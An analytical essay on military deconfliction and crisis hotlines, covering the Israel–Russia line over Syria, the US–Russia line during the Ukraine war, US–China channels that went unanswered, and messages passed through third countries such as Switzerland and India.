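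Israeli and Russian forces never fought each other directly in Syria, according to a Hoover Institution retrospective. The deconfliction line helped prevent a clash, but so did Israel's efforts to track Russian soldiers and Russia's decision not to use its own air defences against Israeli jets.

The Syrian government that Russia had intervened to protect fell in December 2024, but Russia kept a presence at the Khmeimim air base. In August 2026, Syria announced a memorandum that would turn the base into a "joint training center" within three months (Ben Ari, *Syria strikes deal to preserve Russia’s military foothold on Mediterranean coast*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry welcomed the agreement two days later (Sputnik, *Russia Calls Agreement With Syria on Bases Important Step in Military Cooperation*, 2026).

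The Russian ambassador to Israel, Anatoly Viktorov, told RIA Novosti (2026) on 4 September that contacts over Syria continued, including between the two militaries. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) took this to mean that the line between the Kirya, Israel's military headquarters, and Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria still worked. That is likely, but neither report describes a recent call.

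Some now see the arrangement as a model for Israel and Turkey, whose forces could also clash in Syria. In August 2026, Euronews's Arabic edition asked whether Netanyahu could avoid a collision with Turkey after his success with Putin. Whenever Israel wanted to strike forces that Turkey supports, it would again have to choose between warning the other side and keeping the strike a surprise.

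## The US–Russia line for the war in Ukraine

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a second deconfliction line. On the first, which covered Syria, their staffs had at times spoken up to 20 times a day. According to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*, the two militaries used the new line once in its first nine months, apart from the test calls the Americans made to Moscow twice a day.

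### How the line was set up

The line connected US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, with the Russian defence ministry's National Defense Management Center. Defense One's *US, Russia Agree to Deconfliction Hotline As Putin's Attack On Ukraine Escalates* (2022) quotes its official purpose as "preventing miscalculation, military incidents, and escalation". American forces were not fighting in Ukraine, but the United States had sent fighter jets to neighbouring NATO countries, where they were patrolling close to the war.

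The Pentagon asked for the line and Russia agreed, according to Time magazine. Washington had held off before the invasion because officials feared that opening a line would look like accepting an attack on Ukraine.

The Hill's *US, Russia set up military communication line to prevent accidental clash* repeats CNN's description of the line as basically an exchange of phone numbers. Such a simple setup was not necessarily a handicap, since the Syria line had begun with an insecure telephone connection and a Google mail account. The Washington Times (2022) placed the American end at European Command's headquarters in Stuttgart. By November a Russian speaker was making the test calls from Wiesbaden, where the Pentagon had also based the staff supporting Ukraine's army.

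In the line's first week, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said, "We know it works" (The Moscow Times, 2022). The Russians had answered and acknowledged a test call. It was still unclear whether the person who answered would wake a general or pass on an unwelcome message.

### The one known call

An unnamed US official told Reuters in November 2022 that the United States had used the line to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The official would not say which operations. At the time, Russian forces held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and Ukraine feared they would blow up the Nova Kakhovka dam. Russia's reply is unknown.

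When the line opened, a senior defence official said it was not "an all-purpose complaint line" about Russia's conduct in Ukraine. The one known call was close to such a complaint, though an accident at a nuclear plant could also have affected NATO countries.

If the Americans tested the line twice a day from the start, they made more than 500 test calls in the same period. Light use doesn't make the line a failure, because it was set up for rare emergencies. Officials had thought they might need it if a Russian fighter chased a Ukrainian aircraft into Poland, or to evacuate Americans trapped by a rapid Russian advance. Its use during the incidents that did happen is a better test of its value.

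### A belligerent and its enemy's supplier

The US and Russian air forces both flew over Syria, so each had information the other needed every day. There were no American flights over Ukraine to keep apart from Russian ones.

Russia also had a strong reason not to tell the United States where it would strike. The United States was giving Ukraine weapons and intelligence, so a warning could reach the target within minutes. Israel had accepted a similar risk in Syria to keep Russian soldiers out of danger. Russia had less reason to take that risk in Ukraine, because no American units were at the targets. It made an exception in 2024, when it gave the United States notice of the Oreshnik launch.

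The Americans could speak only for their own forces. If a Russian officer had asked them to stop a Ukrainian strike, they could have passed on the request, but any promise would have depended on Kyiv's agreement. They would also have risked appearing to negotiate on Ukraine's behalf without its consent.

The line did not include Poland or Romania, the allies where a stray missile was most likely to land. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) notes that crisis links of this kind connect only two parties. The United States could relay a message for its allies, but that would add a step, and each ally would still decide for itself whether to fire.

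The day after the line opened, the Biden administration postponed a long-planned intercontinental missile test because Russia might have misread it, Time reported.

### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish border village of Przewodów and killed two people. Nobody knew at first who had fired it. An early news report blamed Russia but was later withdrawn. The Russian defence ministry denied responsibility and accused Poland of a provocation.

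This was close to one of the cases officials had imagined for the line, a Russian missile crossing NATO airspace. But the official told Reuters that the Americans did not use the line. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that he had spoken to his Polish and Ukrainian counterparts, but that his staff had failed to connect him with General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff.

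Allies handled most of the response among themselves. President Joe Biden and other leaders held an emergency meeting during a summit in Bali, and Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. That night, a hoaxer posing as the French president got through to Poland's president. NATO ambassadors met the next day, and the alliance concluded that the missile had probably come from Ukrainian air defences, though it held Russia ultimately responsible for having started the war.

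A call to Moscow could not have settled who fired the missile. The Russian government was already denying responsibility in public, and the Americans would have had no more reason to believe a denial by telephone. Radar tracks and wreckage were better evidence. The line might have been useful in the first few hours for telling Russia that NATO was still investigating and had not decided to respond with force. There is no sign that Russia needed this reassurance, but it would have been easy to give.

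### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a remotely piloted American MQ-9 drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighters flew near the drone for 30 to 40 minutes and dumped fuel on it before one struck its propeller. Its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control during a sharp manoeuvre.

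The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador that day, and the American ambassador in Moscow protested to the foreign ministry. On 15 March Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to Sergei Shoigu, his Russian counterpart, and Milley spoke to Gerasimov. Austin said the United States would keep flying wherever international law allowed. Shoigu blamed the Americans for ignoring an area Russia had closed to flights for its military operation.

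Half an hour was probably long enough to call Moscow, since the Americans did so twice a day. But the fighter pilots could see what they were harassing, so an explanation would not have helped. The Americans would have had to demand that the pilots stop, and a staff officer in Moscow would have had to get the order to them before the collision. Protesting through diplomats also fits earlier practice. In February 2022, before the line existed, Russian fighters flew close to crewed American patrol aircraft three times over the Mediterranean, and Washington raised that through diplomatic channels, according to Time.

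Russia had in effect given advance notice by declaring the closed area, but the United States did not accept that Russia could close international airspace. State A could face the same objection if it announced where its drones would patrol over the disputed strait. State B might read the notice as a claim to the area and send aircraft there to reject the claim.

### The drones over Poland

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland over about seven hours on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during another attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot down a few of them. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request if it believes its security is threatened. NATO ambassadors discussed the incursions on 10 September.

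Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to consult the Polish defence ministry. The drones had already crashed or been shot down, so the statement could only influence what happened next. The Polish government did not believe so many drones had strayed by accident, while President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake.

The incident that night left more time for a message than a clash between two armed drones would. If Russia had explained within the first hour what the drones were and where they were meant to go, Poland would have had the information before the last of them arrived. Moscow might not have been able to turn them back, because a cheap drone on a stored route may have no link to its operators. Poland would also have had to decide whether to trust the explanation while more drones were coming. Many of the drones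 turned out to be decoys, but a pilot could not have been sure of that from Russia's word alone.

### Ministers, generals and an intelligence chief

Contacts above the staff level were more important than the line, but they were irregular. Austin and Shoigu spoke six days before the invasion and then not for twelve weeks, until 13 May 2022, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Milley and Gerasimov spoke twice between the invasion and late November.

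Senior officials could deliver messages that a duty officer could not. AFP reported that Washington conveyed its warnings against using nuclear weapons directly and sometimes in person, and that CIA Director William Burns was a key intermediary. A Russian leader receiving such a warning needs to know that it comes from the president, and Burns could also answer questions about it.

Senior officials could also use these calls to make accusations. In October 2022 Shoigu called the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, to say that Ukraine was preparing to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Britain, France and the United States considered the claim false, but they learned what Moscow was prepared to allege and could reject it before anything happened.

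Some of these contacts were secret at first. On 27 November 2024, six days after the Oreshnik strike, Gerasimov spoke to Milley's successor, General Charles Q. Brown, for the first time. Brown agreed to Gerasimov's request not to announce the call, which became public eight days later, according to Meduza's *Russia's top general and U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman discuss ATACMS* (2024). The count of one live call on the 2022 line therefore covers only the period that the unnamed official described, and outsiders cannot tell how often the two sides have used the line since.

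### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

On 5 February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, the United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level military dialogue, according to Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). The United States had halted that dialogue before the invasion. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the revived channel would let Gerasimov's staff communicate regularly with General Alexus Grynkewich, who heads both US European Command and NATO's forces in Europe, and with General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

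Ryan (2026), in *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again*, found the announcement vague. Ryan, who took part in many such exchanges during 30 years in the US Army, writes that the channels had never closed completely but that calls had been infrequent. The new agreement therefore seems to concern regular contact between commanders rather than the 2022 telephone line. It is unclear whether European Command still tests that line.

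Drones kept crossing into NATO territory. Romania became the most active part of the alliance's front with Russia in 2026, according to ABC News' *Russia's escalating strikes in Ukraine increasingly spilling into NATO, Romania says* (2026). On 12 August the alliance's ambassadors met to discuss airspace violations in Romania and Poland (NATO, 2026) and held Russia fully responsible (Dumitrescu, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*, 2026). Allies could agree on a position at such a meeting, but Russia did not take part.

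Russia says it also has a direct emergency channel to NATO. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko said in October that the two sides used it when necessary, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Three days later, he said that anyone could guess how much demand there was for it, according to the state news site Vesti. Neither report links the channel to a particular drone or identifies who is on it. Grushko may have meant the secure link between NATO's top commander in Europe and Gerasimov, which the Institute for Security and Technology listed in 2022. In November, Grynkewich stressed the need to keep channels open to prevent misunderstandings, Vesti reported.

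According to a report in The Times, which the Russian state-owned site InoSMI translated in August 2026, a retired officer was testing a link between the British defence ministry and a Russian operations centre every day in January 2022. The link still exists, but the two sides use it less than before the war. Gerasimov last spoke to the head of Britain's armed forces in September 2022, after a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British reconnaissance aircraft over the Black Sea. Later requests brought a "polite note" saying that Gerasimov was too busy, and an approach by a new British chief in 2025 or 2026 also failed.

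British officials had new reasons to want a conversation by then. In June 2026 a Russian frigate fired warning shots towards a British yacht in the Channel, and in July a Russian patrol aircraft flew dangerously close to the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales. John Foreman, a former defence attaché in Moscow, doubted that the operations-centre line was enough for serious disputes and wanted senior officers to talk directly. Britain could maintain the line, but a call with Gerasimov required his agreement.

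## US–China military channels that were suspended or went unanswered

The United States has had similar trouble reaching China since the 1990s. The two governments have set up telephone links between their presidents and between their defence establishments, as well as several kinds of regular talks. Yet after serious incidents, Chinese leaders and officials have often refused American calls or left them unanswered for hours or days. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace this record from 1999 to 2023. They attribute the refusals and delays to Beijing's political aims and the way the Chinese state makes decisions, and mention no equipment failure.

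### The channels and how a call is made

| Channel | Since | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Officers of both militaries, at scheduled meetings | Review past encounters at sea and in the air, and discuss safety |
| Presidential telephone link | April 1998 | The two presidents | Carry a secure conversation in an emergency |
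| Defense telephone link | Agreed in 2008, video added in 2015 | Defence ministers and senior commanders | Carry secure calls, and notices of major military activities |
| Notice of major military activities | 2014 | The two defence establishments | Tell the other side about activities it might misread |
| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Defence officials and officers, at meetings | Discuss how the two sides should communicate in a crisis |
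| Theatre commanders' calls | 2024 | The head of US forces in the Pacific and Chinese regional commanders | Discuss operations in the region |

The two sides could talk during an incident only through the telephone links and the commanders' calls. The maritime agreement and the working group provide for meetings, where officers can review a near-collision months later. The 2014 arrangement is a nonbinding memorandum, so neither side would break a treaty by failing to announce an activity. The two countries also set up a hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

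A call over the Defense telephone link has to be arranged in advance. American staff ask for a conversation with a particular Chinese official, and the Chinese side decides whether he will take it. If it declines, he doesn't hear what the Americans wanted to tell him. On the line over Syria, by contrast, a duty officer could start explaining as soon as someone picked up the telephone. A text message on the Moscow–Washington hotline can arrive even if the other government would rather not talk.

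The two governments have usually negotiated these channels after a period of tension. Talks on the presidential link began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. American officials proposed a defence hotline in the early 2000s, but China agreed only in February 2008, the year after it tested an anti-satellite missile and refused to let US warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. After the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties in May 2014, the two sides agreed to the memorandum on major activities and another on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. They set up the working group in 2020, after quarrels over COVID-19, the expulsion of journalists and the closure of a consulate.

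This timing suggests that Beijing values the negotiations themselves as a way to repair relations. Agreeing to a channel after tensions have eased doesn't commit a Chinese leader to using it in the next crisis.

### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington called it an accident. A telephone link between the American and Chinese presidents had existed for about a year, but when Bill Clinton called Jiang Zemin, Jiang refused to take the call for several days. He also suspended contacts between the two militaries.

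Clinton wanted to explain the attack, but Chinese leaders doubted his explanation, and a secure telephone would not have made it more credible. The delay probably did little to increase the danger of war, because there is no sign that China was preparing a military response. Clinton had also apologised publicly before Jiang took the call.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard, and China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. He telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer.

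With a quicker answer, Washington could have learned sooner whether the crew were safe and what China meant to do with them, though the collision itself could not have been prevented. Some of the wait may have been ordinary fact-finding, since officials in Beijing had to find out from the air force and from Hainan what had happened. But the ministry apparently did not answer the telephone for 12 hours, even to say that it was still investigating.

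### The suspensions of August 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. China held large military exercises around the island and cancelled planned talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement.

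These cancellations were public and had a stated cause, so Washington knew that Beijing was protesting. The unanswered calls were harder to interpret, because a caller can't tell whether a minister who doesn't come to the phone is angry, waiting for instructions or busy preparing an operation.

The announcement did not mention the Defense telephone link, which formally remained open, but the Chinese officials Austin and Milley wanted to speak to would not take their calls. The reverse happened over Syria, where Russia announced that it was suspending contact but its officers kept talking.

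An earlier conversation might not have resolved the disagreement. Freeman and McFarland report that US officials later compared the events to two trains on a collision path, because each government thought it was acting within its rights. Each knew fairly well what the other intended. A call could still have helped the two militaries keep their ships and aircraft apart during the exercises, which does not require agreement about Taiwan.

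### The balloon of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off the coast of South Carolina after it drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. Wei refused, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

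American officials had understood that the two sides set up the link for just this kind of event. The balloon had no crew, so only officials in China could explain where it was going and whether it was out of control. If the Chinese account was true, they could have used the link to tell the Pentagon so while the balloon was still in the air.

Austin requested the call after the United States had shot down the balloon, when it was too late to discuss how to handle it. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans had already used force and now wanted to talk on their own terms. The call could still have clarified whether either side expected further action. Without it, both governments had to judge that from public statements and their own sensor data.

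The US and Chinese presidents agreed to resume military talks when they met in November 2023. In September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, who commanded Chinese forces in the south. Two months later, the Chinese defence minister declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. This was the first time in a year that the talks had broken down, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

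### The Milley calls

The best evidence that the Defense telephone link can work is two calls Milley made to General Li Zuocheng, the chief of China's Joint Staff. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might provoke a military crisis with China to improve his chances in the November election. On 30 October, four days before the vote, Milley called Li and assured him that the United States was not planning an attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, to tell Li that the American government was stable.

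Freeman and McFarland count the 2020 call as a success and give part of the credit to "Track-2" contacts, which are unofficial meetings of people such as retired officers and scholars. The Pentagon heard through these contacts how worried the Chinese were before Milley called on the official line, so he could prepare and knew which fear he had to address.

The circumstances also made it easier for Li to take the call. He did not have to admit anything, defend a Chinese action or appear to accept an American one. The attack China feared was still in the future, so his superiors had time to decide whether he should speak. China also wanted the information because American forces seemed to threaten it directly. Few of these conditions held when Austin requested a call in 2023. Beijing had no comparable fear of an attack, and talking might have looked like accepting the shootdown.

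One successful exchange doesn't prove that these were the reasons. It is also unclear whether the calls prevented anything, since there is no public evidence that Chinese forces were about to act. Milley was describing the president's intentions, so his words could reassure Li only if Li believed that Milley knew them.

The public record probably makes Chinese officials look less responsive than they are. American officials tend to publicise refused calls, while successful ones may stay secret. The calls to Li, for example, became widely known only in September 2021. But even if a few other calls succeeded in secret, the refusals happened in the crises for which the United States wanted the channels.

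### Seatbelts for speeders

Many American officials see a hotline as a safety measure that benefits both sides. Chinese critics argue that it may encourage the US Navy to take more risks and sail closer to China, much as a seatbelt may encourage a driver to go faster. In their view, rules and hotlines also treat American operations near China as legitimate, when Beijing wants them to stop.

A hotline that made each patrol safer could still leave the number of clashes unchanged if it led American commanders to order more patrols. Suppose American aircraft fly 1,000 patrols near China each year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a clash, for an average of one clash a year. A hotline that halved the risk of each patrol would reduce the average to one every two years. If commanders felt safer and doubled the number of patrols, the average would return to one a year, with twice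 as many patrols off China's coast. If they increased patrols by only 50 percent, there would be an average of three clashes every four years instead of four. Washington would count that as an improvement, but Beijing might not, because it objects to the patrols themselves.

Chinese leaders appear to believe that hotlines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China more often. There is little evidence that hotlines have this effect, but the belief explains China's reluctance to use them. This explanation fits the EP-3 collision well, since the American aircraft was on a surveillance mission of the kind China opposes, but it fits the balloon incident poorly, because the balloon was Chinese and in American airspace.

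China has also signed several of the agreements condemned in this argument. Freeman and McFarland explain the apparent contradiction by distinguishing between negotiating a hotline and using it. They argue that negotiating one helps restore relations after a quarrel, which benefits Beijing, while using it during the next quarrel would mainly relieve the pressure on Washington.

### Silence as leverage

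Chinese military writers began developing ideas about "escalation control" around the turn of the century. Their published work describes a crisis as dangerous but also as a chance to show resolve and improve one's bargaining position. The more recent concept of "effective control" includes deliberate escalation to shape the outcome. A government that thinks this way may not want to reassure its opponent early, because uncertainty adds to the pressure on the opponent.

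The events of 2022 are consistent with Beijing using military talks as a bargaining tool. Cancelling them showed that Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had consequences, and gave Beijing something to restore when relations improved. Contacts resumed about 15 months later, after a meeting between the presidents. But a government that was angry or feared looking weak at home might have done the same, so the timing does not establish that Beijing was bargaining.

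Silence is also a risky form of pressure because the other side chooses how to interpret it. Suppose B shoots down one of A's drones in the disputed strait and doesn't answer A's calls. B's leaders may intend only to show displeasure, but A's commanders may conclude that more attacks are coming and allow their remaining drones to fire sooner. B would then have less control over the crisis and might not know that A's firing rules had changed.

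### Who is allowed to speak

Another explanation is that Chinese officials outside the highest leadership have limited power to make decisions. The Chinese system mainly passes instructions downwards, while the American system lets more people below the top make decisions as events unfold. A junior Chinese official who talks directly to a foreign government also risks being accused of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland conclude that nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has consulted others in the party and government and settled on a response, which can take days or longer.

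Chinese officials describe the same hierarchy in more favourable terms. When a reporter asked in October 2026 how the two militaries would follow up Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's defence ministry replied that diplomacy between heads of state was "the anchor of China-U.S. relations" and guided the military relationship. On this view, officers should wait for their leaders, who decide what kind of relationship the two militaries should have.

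This explanation best fits the 12-hour wait in 2001. Nobody had planned for the collision, and the foreign ministry could not safely improvise an answer about a dead pilot and a foreign aircraft on a Chinese airfield. It also fits the Milley call of October 2020, when the leadership had time to decide that Li should talk.

The need for permission from above is a weaker explanation for the Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2023 balloon incident. Jiang was China's top leader, so he did not need a superior's permission to speak to Clinton, although he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement. In 2023 China's defence ministry gave a reason for refusing Austin's call, so someone had decided not to talk.

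### Unequal power and unequal needs

Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't be as open as the United States in building and negotiating crisis arrangements because it is militarily weaker. Openness is riskier for the weaker side, since information about its forces may expose weaknesses that the stronger side could exploit. In Hu's view, the Cold War was different because the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced.

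Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and keeping that ability secret, ahead of reassurance and risk reduction. Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise attack by the other, which gave both a reason to exchange information. China has less reason to do so if it thinks its safety depends on opponents not knowing exactly what it has.

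These arguments explain China's reluctance to give notice of missile launches better than they explain why it left calls unanswered. Wei could have listened to Austin without disclosing anything about Chinese forces. A weaker state may also need reassurance more, as China did in 2020. If inequality were the main obstacle, Beijing should become more willing to answer as its forces grow. Its interest in new arrangements in 2026 is consistent with that, but the improved relations between the two presidents are a simpler explanation.

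Chinese officials often give a broader reason for their reluctance, which is that crises have political causes. The chief one, they say, is Washington's refusal to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect what Beijing calls its "core interests", which include Taiwan. In this view, a better hotline treats a symptom and may distract from the cause. American officials answer that accidents can happen while political disputes remain unresolved, and nobody expects the dispute over Taiwan to end soon. Both claims can be true, so the two sides mostly disagree about which problem to tackle first.

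A crisis channel is also of limited use when only one government thinks there is a crisis. Washington treated the balloon shootdown as requiring an urgent conversation between ministers, but Beijing apparently saw it as an American overreaction that deserved a protest.

No single explanation covers every case. Central control seems to make some delay unavoidable, because even an official who is willing to answer has to wait for instructions. Leaders then decide whether to answer based on what they think they would gain or lose by talking.

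### From Malaysia to Shenzhen

On 31 October 2025 Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, and then announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called this a longstanding ritual that was unlikely to have much practical effect. More meetings followed in the next year than their assessment might suggest, but there was no crisis on the scale of those in 2001 or 2022 to test the channels.

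US and Chinese officers discussed maritime safety in Hawaii in May 2026. On 4 September China's defence ministry reported that General Yang Zhibin had led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada. Yang heads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the area around Taiwan. The US command for the Pacific and the Canadian armed forces hosted the conference, and the Chinese delegation met separately with representatives of several countries, including the United States. The ministry's account, as given in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), does not name the Americans, so it is uncertain whether Yang met the US Pacific commander.

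Before Xi travelled to Washington in September, the two sides had been discussing how to improve their communication channels, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The visit ended on 25 September. The militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xinhua included the channel for AI incidents in the eight numbered results but mentioned the memorandum in a sentence after them, together with the search for the remains of missing American soldiers in China.

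On 2 and 3 November, US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington for the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Carras and Wang could prepare an agreement, but in a crisis both would have to refer decisions about forces to much more senior people.

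The Pentagon describes this meeting as annual, but China counted it as the fourth. If the count began in 2020, when the two sides created their crisis communications group, yearly meetings would have brought the total to seven, so the group has apparently missed several years.

The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November, and negotiators were trying to finish it before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Russian magazine Profil (2026). If the report is right, Beijing was not the only cause of delay. On 13 November a reporter asked China's defence ministry about rumours that Hegseth and the Pacific commander would soon visit. A spokesman did not confirm a visit and said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogue at different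 levels, Global Times (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum. While the presidents met, officers from the two militaries were in Shanghai for three days of talks under the maritime agreement. They reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules of behaviour over the past year and chose topics for 2027. On 20 November Global Times listed the recent military contacts but did not include a signing. The memorandum therefore appears to have remained unsigned two months after the governments promised to conclude it as soon as possible.

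China's public position has nevertheless become more favourable to such arrangements. At a meeting with the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, Xi called for open channels at all levels and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said better hotlines between China and the United States would help keep the region peaceful. Both statements are quite different from the arguments about seatbelts. But Chinese leaders have supported new channels in calm periods before, then stopped answering when relations worsened.

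### Whether a faster line would help

The long delays between Washington and Beijing have been almost entirely political and organisational. In 2001 the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. If placing a call took one minute, equipment that connected it instantly would have shortened that wait by only a minute. Better equipment also doesn't help when a minister refuses to take the call.

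A text-based channel could help somewhat more. Ruhl, who has also proposed a US–Chinese hotline for AI incidents, recommends adding one. An American message could then reach Beijing without a Chinese minister agreeing to a conversation. Chinese officials could translate it carefully and consult their leaders before replying, which suits a system that discourages individuals from speaking on the spot. Moscow and Washington chose text in 1963 partly because it allowed time for translation and consultation.

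Ruhl also suggests that a fairly junior Chinese officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. The Americans could then learn within minutes that somebody had read it, instead of waiting through hours of silence. The officer would need standing permission to send the acknowledgement, and leaders who wanted to keep the Americans guessing could withdraw that permission. An acknowledgement also commits China to very little. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater glider in 2016, its crew acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them.

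The two governments could use the unsigned memorandum to address some of this by naming the offices that must accept urgent messages, letting duty officers acknowledge them without asking permission first, and committing both sides to keep the channel open when they cancel other talks. None of these steps needs new technology, but each would require Beijing to give up some control over when its officials speak and some of the pressure it can exert by refusing to talk.

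Freeman and McFarland put more hope in contacts too modest to be worth suspending. They cite the regular talks American and Chinese diplomats began in the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognise each other and President Dwight Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. The meetings were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, but they continued and are credited with lowering the risk of war several times. Freeman and McFarland also propose a nonpartisan American coordinator who would keep the post when a new president takes office, and more support for Track-2 meetings. Such contacts could help each side learn before an incident what the other fears, as they did in 2020.

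If an American and a Chinese drone shot each other down within seconds, even an immediate answer from Beijing would come too late to stop the exchange. A text message promising to keep the remaining American drones back could still be useful, because Chinese officers could check the promise on radar without replying. But if Beijing stayed silent, the Americans would have to decide what their drones may do next without knowing whether the Chinese drone fired because of an order, a standing rule or a fault.

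## Messages carried by third countries

The United States and Iran have depended on intermediaries since they broke off diplomatic relations in 1980. In April 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, they agreed to a truce through Pakistan less than two hours before President Trump's deadline for heavier bombing.

### Protecting powers, trusted states and private go-betweens

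A protecting power is a state that represents another state's interests in a country where that state has no embassy. Both governments must accept the arrangement. Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980, and Pakistan's embassy in Washington houses an office that looks after Iranian interests. Most of the work concerns passports and prisoners, but the protecting power's ambassador can also meet the host country's foreign minister and communicate with home over a secure link. The protecting power normally delivers messages as written.

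A trusted state has no formal mandate. Its leaders know people on both sides, and they can propose their own terms or argue with the recipient.

A government can easily disown a message sent through a private go-between, but it is hard for the recipient to verify that the message was authorized. During the Cuban missile crisis, Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, discussed terms for a settlement with John Scali, an American television reporter, who took them to the State Department. Kennedy's advisers thought the terms came from Khrushchev. Feklisov probably had no instructions to offer them, and he and Scali each later said the other had proposed them.

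### The warning of October 1950

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. China's new communist government had no diplomatic relations with Washington. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the line, but not if only South Korean troops did.

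Panikkar cabled New Delhi, and the warning reached Washington within a day with its meaning intact. But President Harry Truman and his advisers distrusted Panikkar because they thought he sympathised with Beijing. The United Nations was also about to vote on Korea, so the warning looked like an attempt to influence the vote. American troops began crossing the 38th parallel on 7 October, and Chinese troops entered Korea on 19 October.

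Freeman and McFarland fault Washington for never asking Beijing whether it should take the indirect warnings seriously. Washington could have sent a question back through India or another country with an embassy in Beijing. A second messenger with no reputation for favouring China would have made the warning harder to dismiss. The warning might still have failed, because the American army was winning and China's own leaders were still debating whether to intervene.

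### The Swiss channel in January 2020

On 3 January 2020, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior general in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Within hours, the United States sent Iran a message urging it not to escalate. The message arrived by encrypted fax at the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and the Swiss ambassador delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif.

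The fax delivered the message in full, and the ambassador could report that Zarif had reacted angrily. But the IRGC controlled Iran's missiles, so the foreign ministry still had to pass the message to the supreme leader and his commanders.

Iran retaliated on 8 January against two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The Iraqi prime minister's office said Iran had told it shortly after midnight that an attack on American positions had begun or soon would, but had not said where. Missiles began landing at about 1:30 a.m. More than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries, but nobody died. Iran then sent a message through the Swiss that its response was over, which Swiss officials reportedly forwarded to Washington within five minutes. Zarif said much the same on social media, so the private message was probably not the only reason Trump did not strike back.

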